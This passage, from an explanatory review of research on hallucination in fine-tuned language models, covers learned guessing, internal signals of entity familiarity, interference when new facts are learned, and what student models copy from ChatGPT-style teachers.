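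Their hypothesis resembles the averaging argument. A model finds it hard to learn the individual answers to unfamiliar questions, because its parameters contain few useful links between the questions and the answers. It can still reduce its total loss on those questions by learning one response pattern that does as well as possible across all of them. Kang and colleagues call this pattern an intelligent "blind guess". In symbols, it is the distribution P that minimises

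Σ L(P, *s*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, *s*ᵢ is the target answer or the reward rule for each one, and L is the training loss. P does not depend on the question. In supervised fine-tuning, it is simply the overall frequency of each answer among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a tuned model would fall back on this distribution whenever it met an unfamiliar question.

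Their cleanest test used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. They trained one model on data in which the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters. For the second, they kept the even spread on familiar questions but made half the target answers to unfamiliar questions B and half C. Both models tended to predict the right answer on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread, and the second model's approached 50% B and 50% C, even on questions whose right answer was A or D.

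This result is hard to explain by ignorance alone, because ignorance gives no reason to prefer B and C. The second model also hadn't just learned how common each letter was in its training data. Half of its training questions were familiar and half unfamiliar, so B and C each made up 37.5% of all target answers, and A and D 12.5% each. A model that guessed according to those overall frequencies would still choose A or D a quarter of the time.

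The TriviaQA experiment tested abstention. Kang and colleagues trained three models on the same questions with different answers:

| Training answers | Behaviour on unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers as familiarity fell |
| The correct answer to familiar questions, "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones | More and more abstentions as familiarity fell |
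| "I don't know" to the same number of questions, chosen at random | A mixture of answers and abstentions, with no more abstention than on familiar questions |

The model trained on randomly placed abstentions had as many "I don't know" answers in its training data as the model trained on well-placed ones. It learned to say "I don't know", but not when to say it. Adding a few thousand refusals to a dataset will therefore do little good unless they match the gaps in the student's own knowledge. The model trained entirely on correct answers still learned to give false ones.

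Kang and colleagues then repeated the test with reinforcement learning, using two rewards. Both gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, but the first gave −3 for abstaining and the second gave 0. A random guess on a four-option question scores −1.75 on average, so guessing is better than abstaining under the first reward and worse under the second. The trained models followed this pattern on unfamiliar questions, both on MMLU (with a fifth option for abstaining) and on TriviaQA. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't prevent guessing by itself, because a reward that penalises abstaining as heavily as a wrong answer trains the model to guess, much as imitation does.

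Kang and colleagues also taught the reinforcement-learning models to abstain before applying any rewards, a step Goldberg had recommended. After this supervised training, the models abstained on about half of the MMLU questions and 40% of the TriviaQA questions. The experiments therefore don't show whether the second reward would have worked on a model that never abstained.

The same pattern appeared in reward models, which score other models' answers. A reward model rated unfamiliar answers as correct when all the unfamiliar examples in its training data were correct, and as false when they were all false. This matters when a better-informed model supplies the examples. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on biographies and plot summaries written by GPT-3.5, and another on texts written by Llama 2 7B, the base model for both reward models. In Llama's texts, the claims unfamiliar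 to the reward model were mostly false. The reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts greatly overestimated the quality of answers on unfamiliar subjects, while the one trained on Llama's texts did not.

They then used each reward model to train a separate language model. Both language models produced about the same number of true facts, but the one trained with Llama-based rewards produced far fewer false ones. It also did better than a model with only supervised training. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the supervised model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. The model trained with Llama-based rewards wrote only that the show was a series of short films featuring puppets.

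Repeating the TriviaQA tests on another base model, Mistral 7B, gave similar results. But each of these models learned a single narrow task, and the question-answering experiments used reference answers rather than a teacher model's prose. The experiments support the mechanism behind the argument about imitation data, but they don't measure how much it contributes to the errors of a general assistant like Alpaca. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that their account best fits entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar. The question about Tanzania's capital may well be partly familiar too.

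### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

A model can only abstain on the right questions if something inside it distinguishes familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. These components, or features, often correspond to recognisable concepts, and researchers can turn them up or down to see how the output changes.

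Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. In the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelt "Michael Joordan".

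The researchers found these features in the base model and then tested them in the chat version, whose training had included refusals. On questions about unknown entities, turning up the "unknown" feature made the smaller chat model refuse almost every time, and removing that feature from the model's calculations greatly reduced refusals. Turning up the "known" feature had a weaker effect overall, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger models. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning probably repurposed a signal the base model already had.

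That conclusion fits the behaviour-cloning argument well. If a base model already has an internal signal for whether a name is familiar, fine-tuning can teach it to abstain when the name is unfamiliar. But if the training answers come from a teacher that always answers, the model doesn't learn to use that signal.

In a March 2025 article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they had the model simply continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When they put the same question to it as an assistant, it apologised and replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure. In the assistant setting, a group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default, and features for known names and known answers suppress them. Michael Jordan's name activates the suppressing features,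 so the model answers "Basketball". Batkin's unfamiliar name does not, so the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially turned up the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport.

The model can give a false answer when this mechanism misfires. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one. Several known-name and known-answer features were weakly active in the Karpathy case, which suggests that the model recognised his name and suppressed the refusal without having a paper to report. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

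The same misfire seems possible with questions about Tanzania's capital. "Tanzania" is a very familiar name even to a small model, so a signal based on names would favour answering even if the model had not reliably learned that the capital is Dodoma. However, nobody has traced the mechanism in Alpaca, and a model trained on few refusals may have no default refusal to suppress.

The evidence for the mechanism is incomplete. The Anthropic researchers had to change the features by large amounts relative to their normal activity to get interesting effects. Turning up the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan, and the researchers concluded that they had identified only part of the mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues also used strong interventions, about twice the normal size of the model's internal activity at that point.

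### Teachers that hedge and students that know more

Many teachers sometimes abstain, and the averaging formula then gives the student some probability of abstaining too. But the teacher abstains only on questions that it can't answer, and there are usually many more that the student can't answer. Suppose a teacher can correctly answer 95 of 100 questions and responds "I don't know" to the other five. Its student can correctly answer 60, all of which the teacher can also answer. If the student can identify the 40 questions that it can't answer, but can't distinguish among them, it imitates the teacher best by abstaining on one in eight of them and guessing at the other 35. If it can't identify those 40, it will abstain on 5% of all the questions, including three that it could have answered correctly.

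A student might do better than this if it could recognise obscure subjects, because the teacher would abstain mostly on those. But it would still be learning to predict which facts the teacher lacks, and these only roughly match the facts the student lacks.

The opposite mismatch occurs when the student knows more than the teacher. With the numbers swapped, the student knows 95 answers, and the teacher knows 60 and abstains on the other 40. The student then learns to withhold 35 answers that it knows. Goldberg predicted this problem for public models trained on GPT's answers, because the two models know different facts. A small model built for one language or profession could easily know things that a general-purpose teacher doesn't. The outcome is worse if the teacher guesses where it should abstain, because the student then learns to give wrong answers to questions it could have got right.

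All of this suggests choosing a teacher whose knowledge is close to the student's, even if a better-informed one is available. In a simple navigation task, Weihs and colleagues found that students learned better behaviour from teachers whose field of view was closest to their own. A language model's closest match is itself, but *Stick to What You Know* (2026), which tests ways of fitting training answers to a model's knowledge, finds that training a model on its own answers is not enough.

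The argument is weakest on memorisation. One reader of Goldberg's post objected that fine-tuning all of a model's parameters also updates its knowledge, much as pretraining does, so a model trained on the title *Solo* may learn the title. That is true for questions in the training data, but it doesn't prevent guessing on new ones. Pretraining doesn't prevent it either. A base model learns to imitate writers who mostly knew their subjects, and it still guesses, as the pickleball answer shows.

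Goldberg's assumption that memorising a new fact is harmless is more doubtful. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found that learning new facts can damage a model's existing knowledge of similar subjects, and that the habit of always answering does not explain the pattern of damage.

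## How learning new facts in fine-tuning damages old ones

Suppose a base model reliably answers that Milan is in Italy. Fine-tuning then teaches it the countries of thousands of places that were not in its earlier training data. None of the new answers contradicts the one about Milan, yet experiments since 2024 have found that such training can make a model give wrong answers about places it used to get right. Training on another model's answers is a particular risk because many of the facts in them are new to the model being trained.

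### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

To study this, researchers first need to find out which facts are new to a model. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, worked with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and with EntityQuestions, a set of short factual questions generated from Wikidata. They put each question to the model after four solved examples of the same kind, and did this ten times with different examples. Each time they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers drawn at random according to its probabilities. They then sorted the facts into four categories, a scheme they call SliCK:

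| Category | Most probable answer | Randomly drawn answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Any result | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Any result | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

One MaybeKnown question asks for the capital of Toledo District in Belize. With some sets of examples in the prompt, the model correctly answered Punta Gorda. With others, it answered Belmopan, the national capital. A test with only one prompt could have classified this fact as either known or unknown.

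### Damage that comes late in training

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. They tested it on other facts, so it had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. They measured accuracy twice, first when it peaked on a separate set of questions, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and again after 50 passes, when the model had memorised every training answer.

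The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, so at the early stopping point it had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the Unknown ones. The Unknown examples had done almost no harm by then. When Gekhman and colleagues deleted them and trained on the rest, accuracy was nearly the same. But after 50 passes, the models trained with Unknown examples did worse than those trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown facts.

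A simple formula fits the results from all the datasets:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*.

Here *K* is the share of the dataset made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer correctly in training, and *U* is the corresponding share for Unknown facts. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86). It predicts that learning all the Unknown facts in a dataset split evenly between known and Unknown facts lowers accuracy by about 4 points. When the model was trained on such a dataset, accuracy fell by about that much, from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

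Those averages include many questions that the model could never answer. The loss on well-known facts was much larger when the training data came entirely from the less familiar categories:

| Facts used for training | Accuracy on other HighlyKnown facts, early stop | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 95.6% | 55.8% |

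Fifty passes over HighlyKnown facts did almost no damage, so long training alone is not enough to cause it. The fall from 95.6% to 55.8% required both wholly unfamiliar data and far more training than gave the best results. A developer who stopped early would have avoided most of that fall. Gekhman and colleagues point out that stopping early is harder with a mixture of many tasks, because each task may have a different best stopping point. Alpaca's training data is such a mixture.

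Some forgetting also occurs without Unknown facts. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained two models only on MaybeKnown facts, stopped when test accuracy levelled off, and sorted all the facts again. About 21% of the HighlyKnown facts had dropped to a lower category in Qwen2-7B, and 14% in LLaMA3-8B. Part of this is noise, because facts near a boundary can change category when the same model is tested twice, but after such a retest Li and colleagues still attributed a significant part of the changes to fine-tuning. Meanwhile, 31% of the WeaklyKnown facts moved up a category in Qwen2-7B, and 43% in LLaMA3-8B, although none of them was in the training data.

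### A 15-point loss and two ways to prevent it

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller models. They use "hallucination" more narrowly than usual, to mean a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, and tested it on HighlyKnown facts held out of training. The questions asked which country a place is in, what the capital of a country or region is, and which language or country a work of art comes from. In a sample of questions, 36% of those about capitals were Unknown to the model, compared with 8–11% for the other kinds.

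Accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93% in the first two passes, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by 15 points as the model memorised the Unknown facts. When Kaplan and colleagues left those facts out of training, accuracy stayed near 96%. Accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell more, from about 64% to 43%. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, accuracy on the held-out HighlyKnown facts ended 11–12 points lower than after training on known facts alone.

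One way to prevent the loss is to train only some of the parameters. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and seems to store many of the facts. The table compares the options, including self-distillation, which is explained below:

| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | New facts learned | Held-out facts answered correctly |
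|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward parts only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention parts only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All parameters, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All parameters, no Unknown facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention parameters lets the model learn the format but keeps it from learning new facts, which protects the old ones. It's unclear how well this works in larger models. In an appendix on these models, Kaplan and colleagues write that limiting training to the attention parameters is not enough, and that developers have to train only one attention matrix per layer. This claim conflicts with their figures for the small model.

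Self-distillation lets the model learn new facts with much less damage. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the format, and saved a frozen copy. They then trained on all the facts with the loss

L = L_task + λ L_distill.

The first term is the usual loss on the training answers. The second term, weighted by λ, grows as the model's probabilities for each token move away from those of the frozen copy. The teacher is a copy of the same model, so the training does not bring in a stronger model's knowledge.

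A model can learn a new fact while staying close to a frozen copy that doesn't know it. In the simplest case, with λ = 1 and without the rescaling of probabilities that Kaplan and colleagues also used, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are the average of the training answer and the copy's prediction. Suppose the copy gives Italy a probability of 0.4 and Greece 0.1 for an unfamiliar town, and the training answer is Greece. The loss is then lowest at 0.55 for Greece and 0.2 for Italy. Greece becomes the most probable answer, while the other countries' probabilities are all halved and so keep their relative order.

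That order seems to matter. Applying the penalty only to the copy's 76 most probable tokens worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens didn't help. Methods that limit parameter changes without regard to their effect on the output left accuracy on held-out facts between 80% and 83%.

### The same test on Alpaca's data

Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset. Another language model picked out the examples that contained facts and turned those facts into short questions. The final test used 229 questions that the base model could answer reliably under the SliCK procedure. AlpacaEval, a separate test, measured how often a language model chose the tuned model's answers over reference answers.

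| Model | Factual accuracy at the end | AlpacaEval preference rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention parts only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

With standard fine-tuning, factual accuracy rose to 86.9% after three passes and then fell by 7.4 points. It ended 2.6 points below the base model, a difference of about six questions out of 229. That small gap is weak evidence that training on Alpaca's data makes a model less accurate than it was before, but the results are better evidence that the later passes undid an earlier gain.

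The AlpacaEval rates in the table are from the fourth pass, which Kaplan and colleagues chose because its answers were rated best. By then, factual accuracy had already dropped to 80.3%. A developer who used these ratings to decide when to stop would have trained past the point where factual accuracy was highest. The small difference in ratings between standard fine-tuning and self-distillation is within the test's normal variation.

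Self-distillation may also protect less than these results suggest. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught new facts to three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 4 billion parameters each. Training on short answers cut the models' typical answer on an instruction-following test from 190 words to 20, and their average scores on five general tests fell by 28.1 points. A penalty like the one used by Kaplan and colleagues, but with a quarter of the weight, reduced the fall only to 20.6 points. The fall was 2.4 points when Shi and colleagues instead applied the penalty to the model's own earlier answers to general instructions, so the penalty mainly protects the kinds of text it is applied to.

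### Guessing, lack of space or interference

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the lost facts. The model may learn to guess by copying a demonstrator who always answers. It may have limited capacity, so that new facts replace old ones when it runs out of space. Or there may be interference, where learning about one thing changes the model's answers about similar things.

They tested these explanations by teaching the model the countries of invented places. In one version, the places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, they had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Both versions used the same kinds of questions and countries, and the model learned all the new facts in each. With a million invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the names looked real, but by no more than 4 points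 when they were random identifiers.

Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate versions by replacing one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of random identifiers. They measured how similar the base model's internal representations of the invented names were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. This table gives the results for 10,000 invented places:

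| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

These results rule out lack of space as the main cause. A million choices among about 200 countries take about 8 million bits to store, and Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model of this size can hold about 3 billion. The random identifiers also need space, 32 bits each for eight hexadecimal characters, but they did the least damage.

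The case against learned guessing is weaker, because Kaplan and colleagues assume that a habit of guessing would spread equally whatever the new names look like. Kang and colleagues found that models can learn to guess on unfamiliar questions and still answer familiar ones correctly, so a model might learn to guess only about random identifiers, which are easy to tell apart from cities. A name like Bergadena looks like the name of a real town, so a habit of guessing learned from such names could more easily affect questions about Milan.

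Another measurement supports the interference explanation. Kaplan and colleagues tracked how far the model's representations of the held-out places moved during training. The representations moved about 5% when the new names were random identifiers and about 11% when the names were realistic. With self-distillation, they moved only about 5% even when the names were realistic. The forgetting and the extra movement appeared and disappeared together, though that doesn't prove that one causes the other.

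### Bergadena and Milan

Interference has a simple mathematical form. Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's store of facts as an associative memory, which links each subject to its answer. Each place *x* has a key *k*ₓ, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. Each country *y* has an output direction *u*_y, another list of numbers. The memory is the matrix

W = Σₓ *u*_f(x) *k*ₓᵀ,

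where f(*x*) is the country stored for place *x*. The score of country *y* for place *x* is *u*_yᵀ W *k*ₓ, and the model answers with the highest-scoring country.

A training step that teaches the model that Bergadena is in Greece adds a term to W. The score of each country *y* for Milan then changes by

η ⟨*u*_y, *u*_Greece − *ū*⟩ × ⟨*k*_Bergadena, *k*_Milan⟩.

Here η is the learning rate, and *ū* is the average of the output directions, weighted by the model's current predictions for Bergadena. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two lists of numbers point in similar directions. The part before the multiplication sign is the push towards Greece, and the part after it determines how much of that push reaches Milan. Teaching the model that Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece gives an equally strong push, but less of it reaches Milan because Loc_fcfb46ee's key is less similar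 to Milan's than Bergadena's is.

The model forgets that Milan is in Italy when another country's score overtakes Italy's. As an invented example, suppose Italy leads Greece by 2 points, and each new Greek town adds 0.01 times its overlap with Milan. If the overlap is 0.7, 286 such towns would be enough to close the gap, provided nothing pushed the other way. In the experiment, though, the new places were spread over many countries, so much of the pushing cancelled out. The imbalance that remains grows roughly with the square root of the number of new facts. The chance of forgetting therefore depends on

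*m* / (η √(S/*d*)),

and falls as this ratio rises. Here *m* is Italy's lead over the next country, S is the sum of the squared overlaps between Milan and all the new places, and *d* is the number of values in a key. The role of *m* could explain why MaybeKnown facts suffered more than HighlyKnown ones, since their correct answers probably had smaller leads to begin with.

The formula is only a rough guide. Kaplan and colleagues derived it from simplifying assumptions that don't hold in their own data, such as that every new fact has a different answer, and they use it only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting. Even some of those predictions fail if we use the measured similarities as the overlaps. S would then be about 40 times larger for a million random identifiers (1,000,000 × 0.45²) than for 10,000 realistic names (10,000 × 0.71²), so the formula would predict more forgetting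 from the identifiers. But the identifiers caused a loss of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the realistic names. The measured similarity probably includes features shared by all text, which would overstate how close the identifiers are to cities for the purpose of recall.

### Facts the model never knew

The model had answered questions about all the held-out facts in these experiments correctly before fine-tuning, so the results provide little evidence about its answers to questions it could never answer. If a model has never learned where a small town is, fine-tuning has no memory to damage, and learned guessing remains the better explanation for a false answer. Many false statements by small models probably concern facts the models never learned.

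The damage to known facts extends beyond those involving similar names. Gekhman and colleagues also tested their models on seven kinds of question absent from the training data. Learning Unknown facts still reduced accuracy, but the effect was smaller, with a coefficient of −3.0 in their formula compared with −8.3 for the kinds of question in the training data. For example, training on where places are could increase errors about who founded a company. They took this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support.

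Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, offer shared wording between questions as another explanation for the spread. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university subject and a university. They taught the small Qwen model about 2,000 of these people in further pretraining, then fine-tuned it on questions. In one set of experiments, they trained it on a reasoning task about unknown people and measured the damage on four variants of the task about known people. Performance dropped by 17–19% on variants with similar wording and by 6–7% on variants with different wording, and in both cases it made little difference whether the meaning was the same. Asking whether a birth year is odd, for instance, is worded much like asking whether it is even, although the correct answers are opposite.

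This result also suggests that the interference in the Bergadena experiment may depend more on shared pieces of words than on related ideas. Kaplan and colleagues describe the realistic names as semantically similar to real ones, but Bergadena has no meaning and resembles real place names only in spelling.

The same study qualifies the advice to stop early. Dang and colleagues replaced all the training facts of one type, such as birth years, with facts about unknown people. After only three passes, average accuracy on that type had fallen from 54% to 25%. Even a small number of unknown facts caused severe errors when the data contained no known facts of the same type, but the damage was much smaller when some known facts remained. Tests with real facts from EntityQuestions showed the same pattern. An imitation dataset may therefore do the most harm on subjects where nearly every answer is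 new to the student, even if most of the dataset is familiar.

### Which part of the network changes

Researchers disagree about where in the network the damage occurs. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a very small transformer (44 million parameters) on biographies of 64,000 invented people. As soon as the model began to learn facts about these people, it also became overconfident about people absent from its training data, though still less confident than about the people in it.

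When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new people, its accuracy on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Fine-tuning on people who had appeared only rarely in its earlier training caused no such collapse and raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%. Mixing old biographies into the new data helped accuracy recover but didn't prevent the initial drop.

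The attention patterns hardly changed during the collapse. Zucchet and colleagues also reproduced the main results in a tiny network without attention. They concluded that the damage is mainly in the feed-forward parts, which fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that training only those parts causes the full loss.

Dang and colleagues, on the other hand, found that learning new facts reduced the model's attention to the person's name in the question. When they added a penalty that kept the output of the attention parts close to its earlier values, the model made fewer errors on the affected type of fact. But that output also depends on the feed-forward parts in earlier layers, so the penalty may have limited changes there too. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that damage elsewhere in the network caused the drop in attention.

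### Hidden facts and erased facts

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, argued that a drop in performance after further training often means that the model has stopped applying its knowledge to the task rather than lost it. They called this spurious forgetting. Dang and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model on unknown facts and finished with a batch of known ones that made up 20% of the data. The model's accuracy on the invented people recovered almost to that of a model trained only on known facts. The final batch helped even with types of fact that it didn't contain, so the recovery didn't come only from relearning lost answers.

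In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain how facts can become hidden in a model. They taught a transformer about two groups of invented people whose hometowns, employers and other details came from separate lists. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose details all came from the second group's list. Recall of facts about the first group collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. The fine-tuning data contained none of the first group's facts, so the recovery must have come from knowledge still in the network.

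Early in this training, almost any answer from the second list is a better guess than one from the first. The model improves fastest by shifting all its internal representations towards the second list, including those of the people in the first group. The facts about the first group are still stored, but the wrong answers now score higher than the right ones. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shift no longer helps and training partly reverses it. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

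The choice of answers therefore matters, at least for a time. When the new people's details came from both lists, the collapse did not occur and recall declined slowly from the start. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the choice made little difference. For realistic names, losses were 38–41 points whether the countries were real, invented or random codes. The two results may be compatible, because Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss after the model had learned all the new facts, when a temporary collapse could already have reversed.

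Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with a billion parameters. When they taught it random facts about invented people, its recall of real facts again collapsed and recovered. When they instead taught it the manufacturers of real products, recall did not recover. They think this is because a product's type gives a clue to its maker, so the shared shift stays useful and training never reverses it. However, the two sets of facts also differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

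In both cases, editing the model brought back most of the lost facts. The edit took the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix and removed its strongest single direction. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edited model also lost some of its new facts, but it remembered more old facts than an unedited model that had learned the same number of new ones.

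Researchers could try the same edit on a public reproduction of Alpaca that gives Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. If the edited model answered Dodoma, that would suggest fine-tuning had hidden a fact that LLaMA 7B still held. If it answered Dar es Salaam again, the cause of the error would still be unclear.

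## What a student copies from its teacher: style, confidence and errors

A teacher's answers may contain facts that the student doesn't know, but the student also learns their wording, mistakes and level of confidence. It can pick up an expert's tone without the knowledge, learn the teacher's errors as if they were correct, and become as confident as the teacher on questions that it gets right much less often.

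### Copies of ChatGPT

The Berkeley study that followed Alpaca in 2023, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), measured how much of ChatGPT's style and knowledge smaller models acquire by imitation. The researchers fine-tuned three base models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, on ChatGPT answers that were already public. These included about 50,000 English conversations from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a published comparison of ChatGPT with human writers, and 10,000 exchanges from two Discord servers. The training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, and each model went through its data once.

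About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Adding more imitation data soon stopped improving the ratings, but using a larger base model continued to improve them. The researchers also used GPT-4 as a judge, and its ratings followed the same trends but favored ChatGPT slightly more.

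This was much like Alpaca's near tie with its own teacher, and it initially surprised the researchers. They then measured style and knowledge separately. To measure style, they compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. The last column of this table compares a second ChatGPT answer with the first, which gives a rough upper limit:

| Measure of style | Base LLaMA | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
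|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The student had fully acquired ChatGPT's authoritative tone after 20 million tokens. This is unsurprising because nearly every ChatGPT answer has that tone, so nearly every training step reinforces it, whereas a particular fact may appear in only one answer.

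One of the study's examples is a question about how "actor-critic" algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method. ChatGPT correctly explained that actor-critic methods add a second network, the critic, which estimates how good a situation is. The imitation model's answer had the same structure, with an opening overview, a numbered list and a closing summary. But it included the false claim that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when standard REINFORCE has no critic. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject is unlikely to notice the error.

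As the researchers added imitation data, the students also produced less toxic text and learned to decline questionable requests much as ChatGPT does. These refusals depend on whether a request is harmful, so they don't teach a student to abstain when it lacks a fact.

### Why accuracy fell with one dataset and rose with another

Gudibande and colleagues measured knowledge with Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google. They also trained some models on a narrow dataset of 6,000 new questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test. ChatGPT itself scored 31 on the test.

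| Training data | 7-billion-parameter LLaMA | 13-billion-parameter LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar questions | 22 | 27 |

The researchers attribute the fall in the second row to a mismatch between the conversational training data and the test. This is plausible because Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches a reference answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full paragraphs can lose points even when its reply contains the right answer. The broad data also raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on summarising news articles from 22.1 to 28.7. The prompt in that task contains the information the model needs, so copying a better-informed teacher is much safer.

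The fall in scores is weak evidence that imitation made the models hallucinate more, because exact matching gives zero to a false answer, an abstention and a correct answer in the wrong format. The scores therefore don't show how many more false statements the models made. Gudibande and colleagues warn that imitating a better model may train the student to guess, but they took that argument from Schulman, Goldberg and others and didn't test it.

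The gains in the third row close 5 of the 14 points between the smaller model and ChatGPT, and 7 of the 11 points for the larger one. Many of ChatGPT's 6,000 answers must have been new to LLaMA, but they probably did little harm because the Berkeley models saw their data only once. Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown facts in fine-tuning did almost no harm until a model had gone through them many times. Meanwhile, the answers that LLaMA already knew could teach it to respond from memory in the expected form.

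Most of the gain probably came from facts that LLaMA had learned before fine-tuning. Six thousand answers can't cover much of a test that ranges over all of Wikipedia, unless ChatGPT happened to write some of the test's own questions. The researchers also describe these scores as zero-shot, meaning the prompt contained no worked examples, so the base model had to infer that the answer should be only a name or a date. Adding a few worked examples to the base model's prompt would test this explanation by showing how close it gets to 22 or 27 without fine-tuning.

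Gudibande and colleagues similarly see fine-tuning in general as a light method for training a model to extract its own knowledge. They also mention possible confounders. For example, ChatGPT may have seen the test questions in training, which would exaggerate the gap between it and LLaMA.

### False statements in the training answers

ChatGPT's score of 31 on Natural Questions also shows that a teacher makes mistakes, even allowing for the strict scoring. Training on a false answer can make a student hallucinate even if it could already give the right one.

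The most detailed audit of Alpaca's data is in *Donkii*. Three researchers took 300 of Alpaca's examples that did not survive unchanged in a version cleaned by volunteers. They paired each one with the most similar example in the cleaned version and looked for errors, without knowing which version was which. In 146 pairs, all three agreed that one of the two examples contained an error:

| Type of error | Number |
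|---|---|
| Noise, such as placeholder text or a repeated instruction | 77 |
| Task that needs an image, a web page or another unavailable source | 29 |
| Factual or arithmetical error | 14 |
| Incorrect output of another kind, such as an answer that ignores the instruction | 13 |
| Too little information to complete the task | 13 |

One of the arithmetical errors gives the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 as 6.4, when it is 6.8.

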